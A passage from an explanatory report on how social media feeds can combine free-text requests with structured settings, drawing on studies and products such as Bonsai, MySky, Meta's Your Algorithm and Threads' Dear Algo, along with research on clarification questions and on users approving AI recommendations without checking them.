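Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Most gaps became apparent only once work had started. Requests about feeds may be similar, because "nothing depressing" seems clear until the system has to decide about a post like D. That is a reason for the system to retrieve candidates before asking questions. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people following instructions also asked mostly after they had acted, to check that they had done the right thing, and seldom asked about ambiguous wording. A preview gives the user a similar chance to correct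 a mistake, before it affects the feed.

Agents also seem less likely to ask about unstated limits than about unclear goals. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, some versions of which left out the goal, the context or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. Without the constraints, agents finished 77.5% of runs, about as many as with full instructions, but every finished run broke a constraint. The agents could not have been expected to follow constraints they hadn't seen, but they also rarely asked whether there were any.

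Huang and colleagues estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. They replaced each run in which an agent asked a question with results from the same task with full instructions. Success rose by 24 percentage points when the original instructions left out the goal, but by only 3 when they left out the constraints. In a feed, the equivalent of a missing constraint is an unstated exception, such as a friend's news about a job in Chicago. The system can produce a complete feed without knowing about the exception, so nothing prompts it to ask.

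Training can make agents ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. It chose correctly between asking and answering for about 84% of all instructions, vague and clear, which implies that it asked needlessly for at least 16% of the clear ones. People who open a feed many times a day might then ignore the questions.

### Teaching a feed while scrolling

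Users can also correct a feed as they read it. In *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*, Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024) asked 24 users of Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok and Twitter what made the posts in their own feeds worth seeing. Their judgements were often mixed. One participant wanted to stop seeing pictures like an offensive one in their feed without muting the person who posted it. Others' preferences depended on their mood, and one suggested being able to mute a category for a day.

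Based on these interviews, the researchers proposed three designs. In the first, when someone likes a post, it separates into parts, including the author, text, images, hashtags and topic, and the user can mark each part with a plus or minus. If someone liked a celebrity's photo from the Grammys, this would show what they liked about it, but it would require one more tap.

The second design keeps these choices in folders, and each folder can produce its own feed. An "Explain" option on a recommended post shows which parts the system predicts the user will like, and the user can correct those predictions.

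The third design divides the feed into stacks of posts, in a size the user chooses, and puts a text box at the end of each stack. Users can then describe what they want after seeing some posts, which may be easier than doing so beforehand. The system also restates their comments in summary as "observations" that they can edit.

Feng and colleagues did not test these designs with users, but a Princeton thesis, *Evaluating Email Digests as an Interface for Intentional Social Media Consumption* (2026), tested a related idea. It extended Bonsai, whose users had to rewrite their descriptions to refine a feed. The extension sent posts in a regular email of limited length, with feedback buttons. Seventeen people used it for several weeks, five of whom received only the emails and did not use Bluesky.

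The buttons showed promise, but redirects made them inconvenient and the system was not transparent enough. Participants described reading the digest as more intentional than scrolling, even when it did not reduce their overall use of the platform. Passive users found the digest suited their habits, while active users missed being able to interact with posts directly. The study suggests that a natural stopping point is a good place to ask for feedback, but it cannot show whether the feedback improved later selections.

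### Will people put up with being asked?

One objection to these checks is that they make relaxation feel like work. Participants told Feng and colleagues that they often used social media to take a break, and one described being in "low focus parsing mode".

Participants generally found answering GATE's questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. In the study by Popowski and colleagues, the interview took longer than writing with advice but required about the same mental effort. On scales from 0 to 20, people rated their frustration at 3.4 after the interview and 4.0 after writing, and time pressure at 2.8 and 3.9, respectively.

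However, participants in that study received $11 for a session of about 40 minutes. The result shows that an interview is comfortable for people who have already decided to describe a feed, but not that people who open an app at a bus stop would tolerate one. Feng and colleagues recommend controls that are always available but easy to dismiss. A system could follow that advice by making a cautious choice about post D and showing a question that the user can ignore.

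### Approval without checking

Even people who willingly answer questions may not check the result. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three firm requirements. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and based its recommendation on the answers. In both groups, two of the three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements.

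| Measure | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Agreement that the assistant understood what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

All four differences were statistically significant. With the questions, people were more satisfied and less often requested changes to suit their preferences, but they also missed more errors in the parts of the decision the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in those parts, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. For example, someone might say they wanted to install the lock themselves and receive a plan that respected this, but with a lock that would arrive a week after the deadline.

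The researchers kept the number of errors the same in both groups. In a real feed, good questions should reduce errors, so users might still end up with fewer mistakes overall, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice. For example, someone who has just explained which climate stories are too depressing may not check whether the system has saved the answer for one evening or permanently.

Long summaries make careless approval more likely. In one example from Popowski and colleagues, the interview turned a two-sentence request for unbiased news into a specification of more than 300 words, which scored posts in several bands and penalised those with too many numbers or no link to a source. Users could correct the specification, but it would have been much easier to approve it without reading it. A system could instead highlight only what it had added to the request, or show two or three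 posts that the new rules would hide.

Explanations carry a similar risk. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not it was right, while links to sources helped them reject wrong answers. A label such as "Shown because you asked for climate policy" might therefore make an irrelevant post seem relevant. Quoting the matching passage from the post beside the user's request would make the label easier to check.

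Zheng and colleagues also suggest that systems run extra checks on the parts of a result they asked the user about, since users examine those parts least. After asking about post D, a feed could check the new ranking against the user's answer and the rest of the original request before showing it. If the new ranking had dropped the climate explainer along with the depressing stories, the feed could correct the mistake without asking another question.

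## Combining free text with structured settings

Once a user has explained which climate stories are too depressing, the system needs to keep that explanation where the user can find and change it. A hybrid control does this by letting the user adjust the same recommendations through both free text and structured settings, which have fixed options, like a slider, a toggle or a list of topics. In the main version of this design, the user writes a request, a language model translates it into settings, and the settings stay visible so the user can see how the system interpreted the request.

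Users can quickly describe what they want in a sentence, and translating it into settings makes it easy to check weeks later. But settings can express only what their designers anticipated, so the translation can lose part of the request.

### How Bonsai turns a sentence into settings

Bonsai, the Bluesky feed builder, opens with a text box, which El Malki and colleagues added during prototyping to give people a quicker start on the settings. The user describes a feed, and GPT-4o suggests where to look for posts, such as accounts, hashtags, searches and existing Bluesky feeds. To find them, it can search a database of 1,277 feeds, 300 lists and 205 "starter packs", which are curated sets of accounts. The user can edit or remove any suggestion and add other sources.

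GPT-4o also divides the description into short rules, which the user can rewrite. Each rule goes under "Include posts about" or "Limit posts about" and has one of that heading's two strengths. The model then scores every post from 0 to 10.

| Strength of the rule | Score | What happens to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly preferred | 8–10 | Ranks highest for relevance |
| Preferred | 5–7 | Ranks fairly high |
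| No rule applies | 3–4 | Stays in the feed as filler |
| Shown less often | 1–2 | Stays, but ranks lowest for relevance |
| Never shown | 0 | Disappears |

The rules are written in words, but each rule's strength is chosen from fixed options. Given "more climate policy news, but nothing depressing", Bonsai might propose a rule against depressing news with the strength "never shown". The user would see that the system had taken "nothing" literally, and could soften the rule to "shown less often". But the setting would not show which posts the system classifies as depressing, so post D, about the country set to miss its climate target, could still disappear without warning.

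Giving each post a single score causes another problem when rules conflict. Post D is about climate policy, which deserves at least an 8, but it is also somewhat depressing, which deserves a 1 or 2. If the model chooses 2, D ranks below a football clip, which scores 3 because no rule mentions football. Any request for more of one thing and less of another will create this conflict for some posts. Scoring each rule separately would preserve both judgments, but the developer would then need a way to combine the scores.

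### How a preset can outweigh the sentence

Users of Bonsai last choose one of four presets (Focused, Fresh, Balanced or Trending), which give different weights to relevance, recency and popularity. Bonsai measures a post's popularity by adding its likes, twice its replies and three times its reposts.

Bonsai combines the three measures with a weighted Borda count, a method from voting theory. In a simple version with four posts, the posts get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points on each measure, from best to worst. The system multiplies each post's points by the measure's weight and adds up the results. The figures below are invented, for a user who has softened the rule against depressing news.

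| Post | Relevance score | Age | Popularity | Points for relevance, recency, popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B. New emissions law explained | 9 | 20 hours | 75 | 3, 0, 1 |
| C. Football clip | 3 | 1 hour | 1,250 | 1, 3, 3 |
| D. Country set to miss its climate target | 2 | 5 hours | 560 | 0, 2, 2 |
| E. Village opens a solar farm | 7 | 10 hours | 44 | 2, 1, 0 |

With equal weights, the football clip ranks first with 2.33 points. B, the best match for the request, ties at 1.33 with D, the post the user wanted less of. If relevance has 80% of the weight and recency and popularity have 10% each, the order becomes B, E, C, D. As long as recency and popularity have equal weights, B ranks above the football clip only if relevance has more than about 56% of the total.

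A user who picked a lively-sounding preset might look at the first of these feeds, conclude that the language model had misunderstood them, and rewrite their sentence even though the preset caused the problem. Previewing the feed under each preset would make the cause easier to find. A "never shown" rule avoids the problem because Bonsai removes those posts before it applies the preset.

### How much work people would do

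Of the 15 participants in the field study, four worked hard on their feeds, five stopped once their feeds were good enough, and six were disappointed at first. One of the four who worked hard spent an extra five minutes adding specific accounts to a college sports feed. They said this sharpened the feed "dramatically" and planned to make it their default. The choice of sources matters because Bonsai can score only the posts it collects. For a new feed, it collects up to 100 posts per source from the previous 96 hours.

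One participant who stopped early would not have gone back into the settings even to remove job adverts. Another liked being able to express their preferences in two sentences, or ten, but said that "having too much individual control is too much effort". A participant from the disappointed group tried to recreate their usual feed of followed accounts, but went back to the original after finding that the posts they cared about came from people they already followed. They also observed that a better feed could save them time but would require them to spend time on it.

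El Malki and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to persist if they had used other feed builders before or badly wanted a particular feed, though they draw no firm quantitative conclusions from so small a group. The participant who regenerated their feeds most often, 16 times, loaded them about 31 times a week, while another regenerated their feed only twice but loaded it 178 times a week. Frequent editing may reflect dissatisfaction or enjoyment of tinkering, so it is not in itself evidence that a control works.

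Displaying the settings usually let participants connect a post to one of their rules, but they still struggled to tell which source it had come from. One participant couldn't decide whether to remove a search or boost it because they couldn't see what it contributed. Another wanted to know how many posts the system had collected and how many it had then discarded. Showing a count beside each rule and source, such as "12 posts today", would be a simple way to give both participants this information.

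Participants also wanted to keep using natural language after the initial setup. One imagined complaining to the feed that it showed too much of something, and having the system update the rules. Bonsai's settings were on a separate website, so users had to leave Bluesky to make a correction. El Malki and colleagues recommend letting people trace a post to the rule behind it and change the rule right there. They also warn that Bonsai's design, in which a large model scores every post, would be too slow and expensive for a big platform. They suggest using language models to set and refine people's goals, and cheaper models for most of the ranking.

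### Sliders before sentences

MySky, another feed for Bluesky, starts from settings. Its creators include Jonathan Stray, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Renée DiResta, of Georgetown University. The control panel follows the order of the ranking process, from finding posts to scoring them and adjusting the mix. A screenshot in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) includes these values.

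| Stage | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Time window | 7 days |
| | People the user follows | 30% |
| | Posts those people liked | 20% |
| | Authors and topics the user has liked | 25% |
| | Popular posts | 25% |
| Ranking | Engaging | 0.50 |
| | Constructive | 0.50 |
| | Politics | 1.0 |
| Diversification | Penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics | – |

The source sliders show users a trade-off that a written request can leave unstated. "More posts from people I follow" does not specify what should shrink to make room. In MySky, raising one source lowers the others. If someone moves the first source from 30% to 50% and the other three shrink in proportion, those three fall to about 14%, 18% and 18%. The user can see these reductions and change their mind.

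MySky also lets users set the weight of engagement, which platforms normally control. Engagement and constructiveness count equally by default, but users can turn either one down, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*, an introduction Stray wrote for Bluesky developers. A "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows where each post came from and how each part of the ranking contributed to its position. The Bonsai participants had asked for a similar explanation.

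The "Constructive" slider lets people adjust how strongly their feed favours posts with qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity, respect and a real attempt to communicate across differences. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) explains that angry posts and strong disagreement can count as constructive if they help people relate across a difference, so a user who turned the slider up hoping for politeness might be surprised. A one-word label can be as ambiguous as a one-word request, and the slider gives the user no room to explain what they meant.

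Researchers have explored value settings beyond MySky. El Malki and colleagues describe an experiment in which ranking antidemocratic content lower reduced hostility between parties without making the experience worse for users, and later work that extended the approach to a library of values. Such settings could help people who recognise a quality but can't define it. They might also suit the Bonsai participant who disliked writing down rules that would create an echo chamber, since moving a slider feels less like declaring a position. A user might turn up "constructive", then refine its definition in free text by adding that sarcasm between friends is fine.

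MySky had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026, and Stray (2026) was still inviting people to join on October 19 in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*. The user count is good evidence that a feed with visible controls can attract people, but it does not show how many of them move the sliders.

MySky's developers also plan to add free text. A language-model scorer, which AT Protocol lists as "coming soon", would rate posts against a prompt describing the user's ideal feed. The developers will then have to decide how the prompt and the sliders interact. Suppose 40% of someone's feed is political and they want 20%. They move the Politics slider down to halve the share, then write "less politics" to describe the same goal. If the prompt halves the share again, they end up with 10%.

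There is a practical reason to have free text update the settings instead of affecting the ranking separately: if a user's sentence and a slider both express the same wish, the system can count it twice. To avoid this, the system could use the sentence to propose a new slider position and let only the slider affect the ranking.

Some settings don't need free text. Substack's *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026) announced dials that let readers see more or less video, favour long articles and mute keywords. A platform already records whether a post is a video, so readers can fully express a preference for more or less video with a dial, and typing it would only add a chance of misreading.

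### Topic lists with room to type

Meta's Your Algorithm starts with a list of topics the system has inferred. Particle.news' *Meta Introduces Instagram 'Your Algorithm' in U.S. as Facebook Adopts Instagram-Style Redesign* reports that users of Instagram's short videos can confirm or remove these topics and add their own, including custom ones. Reacting to a list is easier for people than starting with an empty text box.

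When the control reached Instagram's main feed in June 2026, Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, pointed out that people could not use it to see more posts from accounts they follow. Whatever Instagram's reasons, that request doesn't fit naturally in a list of topics, because "people I follow" is not a topic. The gap matters because 16 of the 36 Bonsai feeds specified sources. In MySky, users can ask for more posts from accounts they follow with one slider.

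Facebook's version adds a chatbot prompt to the topic list. Hutchinson reports that it covers both the main feed and short videos. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question after someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested", and people can answer in their own words. This is a sensible combination because the tap shows whether someone wants more or less of that kind of post, and they can then explain why while the post is still in front of them.

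Threads relies almost entirely on free text, and users have to write their "Dear Algo" requests in public posts. That is harmless for a request about basketball, but few people would want to announce that they are avoiding posts about gambling, miscarriage or an eating disorder. Requests like these need a private setting that lasts longer than the three days Threads allows.

Bluesky has announced Attie, an app in which people can build a feed by typing commands as they would to a chatbot. *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* argues that the app appeals mainly because people will not need to code or learn the details. That helps at the start, but someone who wants to know months later why a post appeared will need a list of the rules in force, because searching an old conversation for them would be tedious.

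| Control | What people write | What they can set | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai | A description of the feed, and rules | Sources, strengths and a ranking preset | Research system, tested in summer 2025 |
| MySky | Nothing yet | Sources, time window and ranking weights | Running on Bluesky |
| Your Algorithm on Instagram | Custom topics | A list of interests | Live in short videos and the main feed |
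| Your Algorithm on Facebook | Requests and answers to follow-up questions | A list of interests | Launched in October 2026 |
| Dear Algo on Threads | A public request | Nothing in the request itself, which lasts three days | Launched in February 2026 |

24matins' *L’algorithme de Facebook va désormais écouter vos consignes* (2026), a French news report from October, describes the Facebook launch of Meta's controls as extending a feature that Instagram and Threads already had. In November, Meta published a guide to Your Algorithm. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, describes the feature as a way to opt in or out of topics, so topics remain the basic unit even though people can now type requests.

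### Options that a model writes and a user taps

Shape Your Feed shows another way to combine language with settings. Meta's system can accept typed or spoken requests through an assistant, and it has a settings page where people can choose topics or enter their own preferences. It also offers the one-tap options that a language model writes for each post, such as a subtopic or a style. These let users give a specific reason without having to phrase it, in a form the system can already interpret.

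Meta's live test covered only these options, not typed requests. Xu and colleagues ran it for several months with adults in the United States and Canada, long enough for the novelty to wear off. The model's suggestions were shown as often as fixed options such as "spam", in the same visual style, and received 76% of selections. That does not show that the suggestions included people's actual reasons. Someone who dislikes a video's smug tone may tap "less about cooking" because it is the closest option available.

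Xu and colleagues also gave some users the new options without the rest of the system. The figures below are changes from Meta's usual system, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | New options only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the controls | +3.30%* | +2.90%* |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70%* |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74%* |
| Viewing related to new interests | −0.029% | +0.16%* |

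On their own, the new options increased feedback but did not significantly reduce dismissals or dislikes. The full system searched for extra posts, removed unwanted ones and re-ranked the rest. The test did not separate these steps, so it cannot show which mattered most.

A separate analysis suggests why the usual ranking might make poor use of such answers. Meta already predicts how likely each person is to press "Show more" or "Show less" on a post. Xu and colleagues compared these predictions for posts that matched a user's stated preferences and posts that did not. At the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of posts exceed, the predicted chance of "Show less" was slightly higher for matching posts (0.208) than for the others (0.199). A platform therefore can't rely on its existing button predictions to reflect what a user has asked for, and needs a separate score for that.

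Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on explicit feedback. People who rarely give it will mostly get the ordinary ranking. The researchers propose asking for preferences when someone's interests seem to be changing.

### What a list of topics leaves out

Suppose someone writes, "Research posts from the academics I follow, and no politics unless it's about science funding." A topic list might store this as an interest in "research" and a dislike of "politics".

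| Post | What the user wants | What the two topics imply |
|---|---|---|
| A followed academic's new paper | Show | Show |
| The same academic's views on an election | Hide | Hide |
| The same academic on cuts to research grants | Show | Hide, if dislikes take priority |
| A stranger's viral post about a study | Not requested | Show |

The topics handle the obvious posts correctly but get the others wrong, because they leave out the exception for science funding and the condition that the posts come from people the user follows. A list with thousands of finer topics could include "science funding", but it would still not specify who should write the posts.

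Translating free text into settings can also add precision that the user didn't express. If someone writes "a bit less politics" and the system sets a slider to 0.5, the screen shows a number the user never chose. People often approve results without checking them closely, so they may leave the number unchanged and later assume they chose it. Marking the value as a suggestion until the user moves or confirms it would make clear that the system chose it.

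The safest approach is to store the original sentence along with the settings and use each for a different job. In the example, the system could quickly search its inventory for posts about research, then have a language model check the shortlist against the full sentence to catch the exception.

The user then needs to see both the structured settings and the free text. If the screen lists only "research" and "politics" while a hidden sentence also affects the ranking, the settings no longer describe the feed accurately. A better display would list the two topics and add, "Only from accounts you follow. Posts about science funding are allowed." If the system cannot apply one of these conditions, the display should show that too, so the user doesn't expect it to take effect.

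### Dividing the work

There is little direct evidence on how much settings add once people can type what they want. The test of CTRL-Rec with Letterboxd users had no text-only version, so it could not show whether people still needed the filters. The Bonsai study had no comparison version at all. The divisions below are therefore based mainly on how each kind of request tends to fail.

| Wish | Where it belongs | Reason |
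|---|---|---|
| A firm exclusion, such as gambling | A "never" switch, with the subject in the user's words | Neither clicks nor a ranking preset should outweigh it |
| How long a request lasts | An end date or timer | People rarely mention duration, and a date is easy to check |
| Language, format or age of posts | A menu or toggle | The platform usually has the facts already |
| The share of friends, news or politics | A slider | The wish concerns the whole feed, and the slider can show what shrinks |
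| Tone, humour or quality | Free text, with example posts | No standard label fits everyone |
| An exception | Free text attached to the setting it changes | Designers can't list every exception in advance |
| The reason for a request | Free text | It helps the system judge posts that the user did not foresee |

An exclusion needs free text to define the unwanted subject and a switch to enforce it. If the system merely adds "no gambling" to a text profile, an embedding model may move the feed towards gambling, as *SteerEval* found with other subjects. A switch turns the wish into a separate instruction to remove matching posts. But a ready-made category may not match what the person has in mind, so they need to be able to describe it in their own words. Someone recovering from a gambling problem might want to avoid betting tips, casino adverts and videos of people opening packs of collectible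 cards, but have no objection to a news report about regulating bookmakers.

Adding a switch does not give the system information it lacks about a post, so the control could also let users choose what happens to posts the system has not checked.

A system should show how long a request will apply by default, because any default will be wrong for some people. After someone types "something light, please", the system could display "Until tomorrow morning" beside the request, with options for a week or indefinitely. Most people would ignore it, but those who meant a lasting change could correct it with one tap, without having to guess how long the request would last.

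Too many settings would make people search through menus again, which free text was supposed to spare them. A developer could hide most settings until a request involves them. For example, typing "fewer long videos" might bring up a slider for length, already set to a proposed value.

### When text and settings conflict

People will forget old settings and contradict them. Suppose someone switched on "never show gambling" in January, and in March types "everything about the Cheltenham Festival", a horse-racing event with heavy betting. The March request is more recent and includes the word "everything", but it doesn't mention the exclusion. The system should show the racing and leave out the betting posts. A firm exclusion should stay in force until the user changes it directly, because a request about something else is weak evidence that they meant to lift it.

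For softer settings, it makes more sense for the newer instruction to take priority, but only for as long as the user meant it to apply. A person who keeps the Politics slider low might type "show me the election results tonight". The feed should fill with results that evening and return to normal the next day. The system shouldn't move the slider permanently, because the person only asked for a change that night.

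A conflict can also arise when a user changes a setting after writing a request, and this kind is easier to overlook. For example, someone writes "more football" in May and sets football to zero in August. If the system still stores the original sentence and later rebuilds the settings from it, football could come back. When a user edits a setting, the system should update or retire the text behind it and show which it has done.

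If exclusions take priority, a person who banned football two years ago, forgot about it, and now asks for highlights of the World Cup final would get an empty page. The system could show a notice that the "no football" setting is hiding 40 posts and offer to lift it for the evening. A single tap is enough for lifting a football exclusion, but it would make a gambling exclusion too easy to lift in a moment of temptation. People should therefore be able to decide, when they create an exclusion, how hard it will be to lift.
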